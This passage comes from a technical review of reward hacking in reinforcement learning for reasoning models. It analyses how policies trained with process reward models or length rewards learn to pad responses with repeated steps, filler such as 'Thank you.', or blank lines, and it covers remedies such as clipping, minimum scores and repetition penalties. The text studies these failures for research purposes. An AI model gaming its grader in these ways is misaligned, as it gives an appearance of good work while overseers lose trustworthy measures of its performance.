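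The grader gave the emoji a low score, but the score was still positive, so it added to the return. Padding can therefore increase the return even when the grader scores nonsense lower than good steps.

To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand. Adding lines such as "Step done." at the end, or repeating a step from the middle, raised the return far above that of the original. They also tried two common corrections, dividing the total by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step. The padded version still scored higher under both corrections when the last sentence was repeated enough times. The average, for instance, rises whenever the repeated sentence scores above the solution's average.

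Two remedies, Clip and Delta, limit the total return. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a useful step scored 0.95 receives 0 and an empty step scored 0.8 receives −0.1. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's, except for the last step, which receives only the reward for correctness. The intermediate scores cancel when summed over a solution, so the return is the first step's score plus the reward for correctness.

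Clip and Delta both prevented the collapse, but the process reward model then contributed little. Across six models, training with them changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

### How repetition develops during training

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the same failure over time in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each training step used 64 mathematics problems with four responses per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and a KL coefficient of 0.001. In the main comparison, the reward came entirely from a learned grader, with no check of the final answer. The software treated every blank line as the end of a step, so the policy could create more steps by inserting blank lines.

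They compared three graders, all trained on Math-Shepherd, a collection of solutions with labeled steps. The ordinary process reward model classifies each step separately as right or wrong. PQM, a process Q-value model, learns to rank the steps of a solution against each other. The third is a conditional reward model, which they propose.

To detect loops, they defined a repeat score using n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For a given n,

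Repetition-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

and the repeat score is the larger of Repetition-2 and Repetition-3. The program first converts the text to lower case and removes code and formulas. Take the nine words "the values of the values of the values of". They contain eight pairs, of which three are distinct, so Repetition-2 is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Repetition-3 is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, so the repeat score is 0.625. A hundred copies of the phrase would score 0.99. Honest text also scores above zero, and more so as it gets longer, because pairs such as "of the" recur. A moderate rise in the score therefore means little if responses are also getting longer.

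Zhang and colleagues plotted reward, response length, repeat score and accuracy for each run. With the ordinary process reward model and PQM, reward rose quickly, responses became excessively long and the repeat score neared its maximum, while accuracy fell. With the conditional reward model, training remained stable and accuracy on MATH500 improved. They rescaled each reward curve to its own minimum and maximum, so the plot shows when each reward rose but not which grader gave the highest rewards.

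The collapsed responses often begin sensibly. In one, the policy sets up the correct equations for an arithmetic sequence, makes an error in the final multiplication, and starts the solution again. It then repeats the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" several times before writing line after line of "Let" and "Let9". In another response, to a problem about how many residents of a town own four different objects, the policy defines the sets correctly and then repeats an unrelated instruction about the values of a function.

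### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule to training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and every later step gets zero.

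A nine-step solution illustrates the difference between defining the return as the sum of rewards and defining it as their minimum. The first three steps only set up the problem. Under the sum, those steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six steps of the actual solution all have negative returns. Training would therefore make the policy more likely to set up a problem and less likely to solve it. Under the minimum, all nine returns are negative, and the largest penalty, −0.32, falls on the first incorrect step.

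With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the policy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with a checker alone.

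Taking the exact minimum of the step scores removes the incentive to pad, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. However, Cheng and colleagues implemented an approximation. It takes a weighted average of the scores in which a step with score r has a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1), so low scores count most. A solution with one step at 0.8 and three at 0.95 has a weighted average of 0.86. Adding 20 more steps at 0.95 reduces the weak step's share of the total weight and raises the average to 0.93. Some incentive to pad therefore remains, but it is bounded, since adding steps at 0.95 cannot raise the average above 0.95.

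The minimum also creates the opposite incentive, because if more steps can only lower the return, the safest response is one harmless step. At training step 270, the grader's reward rose while the share of correct answers, which was recorded but not used as a reward, dropped sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues observed this length collapse in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone. They attribute it to the grader scoring each step using only the words up to that point, so that "Thank you." gets a high score whether or not a solution follows.

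A poorly chosen baseline caused another failure. In one version, the algorithm subtracted the other responses' average step score once for every step. If two responses had equal total scores, the one with more steps scored lower after the subtraction, so the policy learned to write its whole response as a single step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length.

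### Tying each step to the final answer

The conditional reward model of Zhang and colleagues estimates, for each step t, a probability h(t) that the reasoning goes irrecoverably wrong at that step, given that it was sound until then. Multiplying 1 − h(t) over all the steps gives S, the estimated probability that the final answer is right. The reward for a step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

and the rewards for a complete response add up to log S. The steps therefore divide up a single prediction about the outcome. To train the grader, Zhang and colleagues raise S on correct solutions and lower it on wrong ones. On wrong solutions they also raise the probability that the failure occurred at the labelled step.

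Rewards under this formula are never positive, so a filler step gets a reward of zero at best. If the grader assigns each filler step a 1% chance of ruining the solution, 100 such steps reduce S by 63%.

The table below applies three rules to invented responses, treating each step score as the probability that the step is sound.

| Response | Sum | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful steps at 0.95 | 3.80 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
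| Ten empty steps at 0.8 | 8.00 | 0.80 | −2.23 |
| Four useful steps, then ten empty ones | 11.80 | 0.80 | −2.44 |
| "Thank you." at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.03 |

The sum gives the padded solution the highest reward. The minimum and the logarithms rank the useful solution above both padded responses, but they rank "Thank you." highest. Either rule avoids length collapse only if the grader gives near-empty replies a low score.

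Zhang and colleagues' further experiments support part of this. When they took the logarithms of the ordinary process reward model's scores, or of PQM's, responses got shorter, as the last column predicts. Using 1 − h(t) directly as the reward, without the logarithm, also made responses shorter, even though a sum of positive scores should have encouraged longer ones, so the arithmetic of the rule evidently doesn't explain everything about these runs. All three variants reached 71.4% on MATH500, compared with 77.8% for the full method.

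| Reward | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 34.1% | 34.3% | 13.3% | 52.5% |
| Minimum of step scores | 76.0% | 30.8% | 36.7% | 26.6% | 70.0% |
| Conditional reward model | 77.8% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 67.5% |
| Checker only | 76.2% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 62.5% |

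The first two rows probably describe the policies before they collapsed, because their MATH500 accuracy is close to the 71.8% that Cheng and colleagues measured for the untrained model. The conditional reward model outperformed the checker on all five tests, though its lead on AIME 2024 is only four problems.

Zhang and colleagues justify their formula with potential-based reward shaping, a technique for adding step rewards without changing which policy is best under the original reward. But the runs without a checker had no original reward. The policy was maximizing the grader's estimate of S, and the theory's guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate.

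### Repetitive answers that pass the checker

Combining a learned grader with a checker can help. Cheng and colleagues supplied reference answers for 800 of their 8,000 problems and used the minimum of the step scores throughout. Training was about as stable as with a checker alone, and average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose to 53.3%, their best result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

In a run with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B that doubled the weight of the process reward, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, long and repetitive responses were all wrong, so the checker gave them no reward. At step 361, some repetitive responses began to reach the right answer, and the checker gave these responses, including their repeated passages, the full reward of 1. Within five updates, reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

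Cheng and colleagues conclude that the repetitive correct answers caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but giving such answers a reward of 0 instead of 1 did not help much. They think the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. The repetitive correct answers may instead have been an early symptom of a collapse already under way. In either case, the process reward model did not stop the collapse, and Cheng and colleagues point out that its training data contained no examples of endless repetition.

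### Good at selection, unreliable in training

In the repetitive runs, the grader gave filler a positive score, the algorithm added the scores together, and training moved the policy towards text unlike anything in the grader's training data. The last condition matters because the same grader helps when it only has to choose among existing solutions. Given 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem by a fixed model, Cheng and colleagues' grader picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt by that model. Yet every policy they trained on this grader's scores alone eventually learned to exploit it. A fixed model rarely answers a mathematics problem with "Happy Birthday.", so the grader's error on such replies has almost no effect on selection, but in training the same error draws the policy towards them.

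This is overoptimization of a reward model, in which continued training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or declines. It can happen without step scores or visible repetition. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case with a preference reward from a model trained to predict which of two answers is more helpful. The reward model's 66,000 training pairs all concerned questions that did not require reasoning. DeepSeek-AI had guarded against obvious biases, for example by balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, but a plot in the supplement shows the reward rising as performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

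A language model that grades against a written list of criteria (a rubric) has similar problems. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a judge that scored each story from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model, according to an independent judge, levelled off at about 55–65%, and entropy declined. The stories did not degenerate into loops. The judge gave each whole story one bounded score, so adding text could not raise the reward without limit, as it can when step scores are added up.

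Motwani and colleagues replaced the absolute scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories in a group, and each story's reward is the fraction of the other stories it beats. If the judge picks a winner for every pair, the average reward in a group is always 0.5, so it can't approach its maximum as the absolute score did. They also added a new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the weight, so that the policy wouldn't overfit to a fixed target. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps. On their fiction benchmark, the resulting policy beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% with the fixed rubric, and human readers preferred its stories 70.5% of the time.

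## Length rewards that produce padding

Rewarding length can teach a policy to repeat itself, even when a program checks every answer correctly and there is no trained grader that could miss the repetition. Length rewards are tempting because responses grew longer as accuracy rose in successful runs, such as those behind *DeepSeek-R1*.

Length is a poor proxy for good reasoning. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, measured the length of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to problems from the AIME 2024 competition. Correct responses averaged 7,634 tokens and wrong ones 19,420. Hard problems probably account for much of the gap, since they take more tokens and cause more errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that long responses result from better reasoning and do not cause it.

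### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, introduced a length reward because responses were growing too long without one. They had first trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no other reward. Responses grew until they filled the context window, which holds 16,384 tokens including the prompt. Those that reached the limit were cut off before giving an answer, and training accuracy fell, at some points almost to zero.

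Their replacement depends on length as well as correctness. Short correct answers earn more than long correct ones, to save computation. Long wrong answers lose less than short wrong ones, to encourage the policy to think for longer when it is unlikely to be right. For a response of L tokens, with a limit of L_max, the reward is

r_L + ½ (r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

where r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward just below the limit. For correct answers, r₀ is 2 and r_L is 1. For wrong answers, r₀ is −10 and r_L is 0. Any response that reaches the limit gets −10. With a limit of 14,336 generated tokens, the formula gives these rewards:

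| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 | 12.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 | 10.39 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 | 6.50 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 | 2.61 |
| 14,335 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 14,336 (the limit) | −10.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 |

Lengthening a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens adds 7.07 points, while solving the problem at the original length would add 10.39. Padding therefore adds about two thirds as much reward as solving the problem, and it requires no mathematical ability. The table also shows that the reward gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks as responses get longer, to one point just below the limit.

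As Yeo and colleagues intended, the cosine reward kept response length and training accuracy steadier than the plain reward did. Scores on other tests also improved. The padding appeared only after more training.

### Repetition on hard problems

To study the padding, Yeo and colleagues compared a run that used the cosine reward alone with one that also penalized repetition. Both runs started from Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, which had been fine-tuned on long solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Both used PPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight passes through the data, 16 responses per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

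Without the penalty, the policy eventually began repeating itself to lengthen its responses to hard questions instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often. Yeo and colleagues counted this word as a rough measure of branching, which is when the policy drops one approach and tries another. The run with the penalty produced shorter responses and scored better on the tests.

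The evidence for repetition is mostly descriptive, since Yeo and colleagues report no repetition rate. The word count is only indirect evidence, because a policy can also branch less when it picks a good approach sooner.

They also observed that the pressure to lengthen responses was strongest when training accuracy was low, which led to more repetition and called for a stronger penalty. The formula explains why. Over any stretch of length, a wrong answer gains ten times as much as a correct answer loses. Suppose the policy solves a share p of its problems, and extra text has no effect on p. Lengthening every response from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens then changes the average reward by

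0.707 × (10 − 11p)

The average gain from padding is 6.29 points at 10% accuracy, 3.18 at 50%, and only 0.07 at 90%. Useless text increases the average reward until accuracy passes 10/11, or about 91%. A policy that can identify the problems it is likely to fail can get an even higher reward by padding only those, which fits the repetition on hard questions.

The reward's parameters matter as well as its shape. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for a correct answer rise with length, from 0 to 10, response length increased sharply and the policy became less able to finish within the context window. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also made responses longer. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, with the policy needing more confidence in an answer before it stops. For example, at half the length limit, a response with the standard parameters has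 a positive expected reward only if it is at least 77% likely to be right. If correct answers earn between 10 and 9 instead of between 2 and 1, the threshold falls to 34%.

### Penalizing the repeated tokens

The repetition penalty works on n-grams of N tokens. A program reads the response from the beginning and lists every n-gram it finds. When it finds one already on the list, it penalizes each token in that n-gram.

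Take the text "let us check again let us check again", with N set to 3 and each word counted as one token.

| Starting word | N-gram | Already on the list? | Words penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | let us check | No | None |
| 2 | us check again | No | None |
| 3 | check again let | No | None |
| 4 | again let us | No | None |
| 5 | let us check | Yes | 5, 6, 7 |
| 6 | us check again | Yes | 6, 7, 8 |

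The program penalizes each of the four words in the second copy of the sentence but none in the first. Words 6 and 7 each belong to two repeated n-grams, but the program penalizes them only once because it sets a word's penalty instead of adding to it.

The runs used N = 40 and a penalty of −0.05 per token. One more token raises the cosine reward of a wrong answer by at most 0.0011, so the penalty on a repeated token is about 46 times the most that token can add. Because N is large, a solution can reuse formulas and phrases it has good reason to repeat, but some padding also escapes the penalty. A 20-token sentence can appear twice without penalty, because the two copies together contain only one 40-token sequence. A third copy triggers the penalty, which then applies to the second copy too.

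Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than as a single deduction for the whole response, which penalizes the sound opening steps as much as the loop.

Even a penalty placed on the right tokens also counts against earlier ones, because PPO credits each token with all the rewards that follow it. If a response sets up a problem correctly and then repeats itself for 5,000 tokens, the full 250 points of penalties count against the setup. Discounting prevents this by multiplying a reward that arrives k tokens later by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a penalty counts for 37% of its value 100 tokens earlier and for less than 1% 500 tokens earlier. The total penalty counted against any one token cannot exceed 0.05/0.01, or 5 points.

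The correctness reward needs the opposite treatment because it arrives only once, at the end, and the early steps should get some of the credit. Even with γ at 0.999, the first token of a 5,000-token solution would receive only 0.7% of the reward. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave the two rewards separate discount factors and tried several combinations in shorter runs.

| Discount on correctness | Discount on repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
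|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

TheoremQA tests the use of theorems from mathematics, science and finance, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. Mild discounting of the penalty, at 0.999, beat no discounting on three of the four tests. The stronger factor of 0.99, which Yeo and colleagues used in the main comparison, helped only on MATH-500. These results give modest support for discounting the penalty. There is strong evidence against discounting correctness, because with both factors at 0.99 the policy ended up worse on every test than before training.

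As the correctness discount fell, the policy used "alternatively" more often, because it quickly gave up on any approach that did not seem likely to produce an immediate answer. Results here got worse as branching increased, so the drop in "alternatively" under the cosine reward is not by itself evidence that reasoning got worse.

### Rewarding length in every response

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler formula:

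reward = L / L_max + c

where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, whatever their lengths, so the weights look safe. But unlike the cosine reward, this formula also pays correct answers to grow, so the incentive to pad remains however accurate the policy becomes.

The formula can also give a higher reward for never finishing. If a response that runs into the limit counts as wrong, it receives 1 − 1 = 0. A response that stops at half the limit with probability p of being right receives 2p − 0.5 on average. When p is below 25%, running into the limit therefore gives a higher average reward than answering at half the limit.

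During training, responses grew longer, fewer finished within the limit, and accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues call this length hacking. The drop in accuracy they report came from missing answers, and they don't mention repetition, so this failure differs from the one on Llama-3.1-8B even though the incentive is similar.

They tried several other ways of encouraging length, including training only on questions whose correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones, and leaving unfinished responses out of the update so that the policy wasn't penalized for them. All the methods lengthened responses, but only one did so without reducing accuracy. It replaced the length term with a count of words such as "wait", "verify" and "however", divided by 20 and capped at 1. A policy can insert these words without reasoning, but using more than 20 earns no extra reward.

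### Newlines in place of reasoning

A length cap does not stop a model from padding responses that fall below it. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. Its reward had six terms, including one that gave 1 point for a response of 150 to 400 tokens and nothing outside that range. Some policies reached the required length by printing blank lines or repeating identical steps. This usually began early in training and could cause a sudden collapse from which the policy never recovered.

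The models did not reliably write out their reasoning. Suppose such a model typically writes 90 tokens. Adding ten tokens of real reasoning earns nothing extra, but adding 60 newlines earns the full point. With only four responses per question, a padded response may be the only one in its group to earn the length reward, and training then makes newlines more likely.

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a stepped length reward of 0.5 from 100 tokens and 1 above 150. The lower step rewards a slightly fuller explanation, so length can grow gradually. They also gave zero reward when more than five newlines appeared in a row. They report no separate results for the two changes, so it is unclear how much the stepped reward contributed. The newline rule alone would stop the most obvious padding, but not repeated reasoning steps.

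### A length reward that did not increase repetition

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, went further and trained without any correct answers. A response earns 1 point if it puts a valid mathematical expression in the required answer box. The length term uses x, the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and a turning point p, normally 0.5:

- 1 − (1 − x/p)² when x is at most p
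- 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² when x is greater than p

The length term rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response in the wrong format never receives more than 0.

Training with this reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three mathematics tests from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when the reward was correctness. The format term alone raised accuracy to 51.6%, which is most of the gain. Accuracy improved even though this reward seems even easier to exploit than the others, since a wrong answer scores as high as a right one. Xin and colleagues argue that the base model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly taught it to use it.

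Xin and colleagues measured repetition as the length of the longest repeated passage in a response divided by the length of the whole response. This ratio was high at the start, mainly because the untrained model printed its answer box over and over. It fell sharply within 15 steps and then stayed stable, but some repetition remained. In one example, the policy reached an impossible result on a problem about dog walkers, wrote that it would solve the equation again, and then repeated the same working several times. They acknowledge that this may be a way of exploiting the length reward.

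The next table compares what a wrong answer in the correct format earns under the three formulas.

| Length as share of limit | Cosine reward | Linear reward | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −8.54 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| 50% | −5.00 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 75% | −1.46 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

The cosine reward penalizes responses that reach the length limit, but until then the reward for a wrong answer keeps rising as the answer gets longer. Under the format-and-length reward, extra text starts to lower the score at half the limit.

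Xin and colleagues' experiments suggest that this early downturn kept length under control. When they set p to 1, which removes the downturn, responses quickly approached the limit. When they reran the linear reward of Chen and colleagues, 52.9% of responses exceeded the limit by step 54. The position of the peak mattered little for values of p from 0.4 to 0.8, which gave average accuracies between 55.4% and 57.4%. A peak at 0.1 was too early and made responses shrink until accuracy declined, which length penalties can also do.

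The starting model is a less likely explanation for the controlled length, because the linear reward failed in the same setup. The format-and-length reward also raised the accuracy of a model derived from Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7% to 35.7%, so the accuracy gain was not limited to Qwen.

These comparisons explain runaway length better than repetition, because Xin and colleagues report how many responses in the failed runs exceeded the length limit but not how repetitive they were. Their policy also had less opportunity to pad. It could write at most 3,072 tokens, while the Llama model of Yeo and colleagues could write 14,336 and had already learned to write long solutions. The policy's average response length rose by only 14% after its initial decline. Yeo and colleagues saw repetition only after enough training, and their full schedule used 960,000 responses, while Xin and colleagues used roughly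 100,000 over 100 steps.

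## Length penalties that shrink reasoning until it fails

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers often add a reward term that favors short responses. Once the policy has trimmed its padding, the same term can lead it to cut reasoning it needs. *Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early experiment in which simply favoring shorter rollouts drastically reduced both length and accuracy.

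Developers also have to decide whether to apply the length penalty to wrong answers. Long failures waste the most computation, which is a reason to penalize them, but the policy may have answered wrongly because it stopped too early.

### A comparison on one small model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with rewards that differ in how they treat length. Their general formula is

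r = c + c · α · f(ℓ) − (1 − c) · β · f(ℓ) + format

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens. In the main comparison f(ℓ) is 1 − ℓ/L, with L the limit of 8,192 tokens. The format term adds 1 if the response marks its reasoning and its final answer properly. The weight α sets the bonus for short correct answers, and β sets the penalty on wrong ones.

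Lee and colleagues kept α at 0.3 and set β to 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Each run used GRPO for 1,200 steps with 16 responses per problem. They count a run as collapsed if the mean reasoning length falls below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the mean number of tokens per response. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

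| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
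| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the two runs without it. By step 400, the run with β at 0.01 had cut length by almost half and lost only one point of accuracy, but it lost another 22 points over the next 400 steps.

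Lee and colleagues take this run as evidence that even a tiny penalty on wrong answers triggers collapse, since 0.01 is a thirtieth of the bonus for short correct answers. But the second run with β at 0, which had no such penalty, declined in almost the same way. The bonus, which was the same in all five runs, could explain both declines.

The collapse criterion applies only to reasoning tokens, but the token counts in the table include the final response. Lee and colleagues mark the run with β at 0.10 as collapsed from step 1,000, when its responses averaged 1,392 tokens. If fewer than 500 of those were reasoning, about 900 or more must have been in the final response. The length term ignores the final response, so a policy could raise its reward by leaving the reasoning section almost empty and solving the problem in the final response.

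Lee and colleagues describe a warning sign that fits this explanation. In runs that later collapsed, the share of groups whose responses all received the same reward passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%. When every response's reward includes a length term, rewards can tie only if the reasoning lengths do too. Such ties would be unlikely at 1,000 tokens but unsurprising if the reasoning had shrunk to zero. Sample outputs would show whether it had.

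### How each reward treats wrong answers

Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods that applied a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that had no such signal or used a yes-or-no length limit. That makes 14 methods, but the experiment had 11 configurations and the appendix gives formulas for only nine. They do not explain the difference, which might come from counting repeated runs separately.

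Eight of the nine formulas are in the next table, where one row covers the three nonzero values of β. The ninth is ACOER, the remedy described below. GRPO+LP, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut are existing methods that Lee and colleagues reimplemented. The table shows the reward for a response of 1,000 or 5,000 tokens, excluding the format term.

| Reward | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 5,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 5,000 | Result |
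|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Stable |
| β = 0 | 1.263 | 1.117 | 0 | 0 | One of two runs collapsed |
| β = 0.10 (0.01 and 0.05 are similar) | 1.263 | 1.117 | −0.088 | −0.039 | Collapsed |
| GRPO+LP | 0.963 | 0.817 | −0.037 | −0.183 | Collapsed |
| GRPO-LEAD | 0.885 | 0.543 | −1 | −1 | Collapsed |
| ReCut | 0.001 | 0.0002 | −0.001 | −0.0002 | Collapsed |

As printed, GRPO-LEAD's reward gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, so it belongs with the rewards that depend on length only for correct answers. Moving it there weakens the contrast with rewards that also depend on length for wrong answers, because training collapsed in two of the three runs that gave a fixed length bonus only to correct answers.

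The table also shows a problem with the sign. With β at 0.10, the penalty is larger for the short wrong answer than for the long one, and the same is true of ReCut. Only GRPO+LP penalizes the long wrong answer more. If the printed formulas match the software, most of the runs that were supposed to punish long failures punished short ones more.

### Why the size of the penalty can cancel out

Suppose a reward penalizes wrong answers for their length, as Lee and colleagues assume in their theory, and the policy gives four wrong answers to a problem, with 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 reasoning tokens. The mean is 1,015 and the standard deviation is 11.2. Each answer's advantage is the mean length minus its own length, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty weight, so a weight of 0.01 gives the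 same advantages as a weight of 0.10.

These advantages are large. Because it is 15 tokens shorter than average, the shortest of the four failures gets a larger advantage than the 1 that a correct solution would get in a group where half the solutions are correct.

The cancellation isn't quite complete in practice because of the tiny constant in the denominator. With a constant of 0.0001 and a weight of 0.01, the largest advantage in the example drops from 1.34 to 0.16. But if the lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, the same constant reduces the advantages by only 8%.

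The weight does matter in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, because the gap between the two sets the standard deviation, at roughly 0.5. With a weight of 0.01, an extra 1,000 tokens in a wrong answer lowers its advantage by about 0.002, which is negligible. With the bonus weight of 0.3, an extra 1,000 tokens in a correct answer lowers its advantage by about 0.07.

A tiny penalty can therefore do serious harm only through groups in which every answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, 2.8% of its groups of 16 answers will be entirely wrong. If it solves the problem 70% of the time, this almost never happens. The actual share of such groups in training depends on how difficulty varies across the training set. If the policy always fails on a tenth of the problems, at least a tenth of its groups will be entirely wrong.

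When every answer in a group is wrong, the update favors only brevity. If the policy then reasons too briefly to solve some problems it used to solve, more groups become entirely wrong, and the pressure to be brief grows. Applying the length penalty only to correct answers avoids this loop, because all wrong answers then receive the same reward, and a group of only wrong answers contributes nothing to the update.

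However, the same cancellation affects groups in which every answer is correct. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no error. In those groups, the brevity bonus determines all the advantages, whatever its weight. Such groups were probably common in these runs, since the model already solved 88.8% of MATH-500 before training. Restricting the length term to correct answers leaves this pressure to shorten them in place, which could explain why one of the runs with β at 0 collapsed.

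### What survives of the theory

A normalized advantage in a group of G responses can never exceed the square root of G − 1, which is about 3.9 for 16 responses. It reaches that value only when 15 responses tie and one differs. This bound rules out Lee and colleagues' stronger claim that, in groups of wrong answers, the advantages diverge to infinity and produce explosive updates as the lengths converge.

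The formal argument uses a group of two wrong answers, whose advantages are correctly given as 1 and −1. It then takes the standard deviation to zero while holding the difference in length fixed. This is impossible, because with two responses the standard deviation is always half the difference, so the ratio between them is constant. If anything, the constant added to the standard deviation makes the advantages shrink to zero as the lengths converge.

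The sign in the printed formula for β matters more, because it makes the reward for a wrong answer rise as the answer gets longer, whereas the proof assumes that the reward falls. With this formula, the 1,000-token failure in the example would have an advantage of −1.34 and the 1,030-token failure +1.34, so training would lengthen wrong answers.

The results fit the printed formula slightly better than they fit the theory. At step 600, the runs with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 averaged 1,598, 1,823 and 2,912 tokens, so length shrank most slowly with the largest β. Lee and colleagues expect larger values to speed up the shrinkage and attribute the timing to early fluctuations. They may be right, since each value had only one run and the difference could be chance.

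GRPO+LP is the only printed reward that clearly tests a penalty on long failures. The model trained with it fell from 86.8% accuracy at step 400 to 68.0% at step 1,200, when its responses averaged 561 tokens. GRPO+LP also reduces the reward for longer correct answers, at the same rate as in the runs with β = 0. One of those runs also collapsed, ending at 591 tokens. The penalty on long failures may therefore have contributed to the GRPO+LP collapse, but a single run isn't enough to tell how much.

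The arithmetic of the cancellation still holds, so a small length-penalty weight gives no protection in groups whose responses differ only in length. Penalizing long failures also pushes the policy to shorten its reasoning where it may need to reason for longer. The experiments do not show that this was the main cause of the collapses, or that a continuous length signal on wrong answers makes collapse inevitable.

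### The stable run did worse on hard problems

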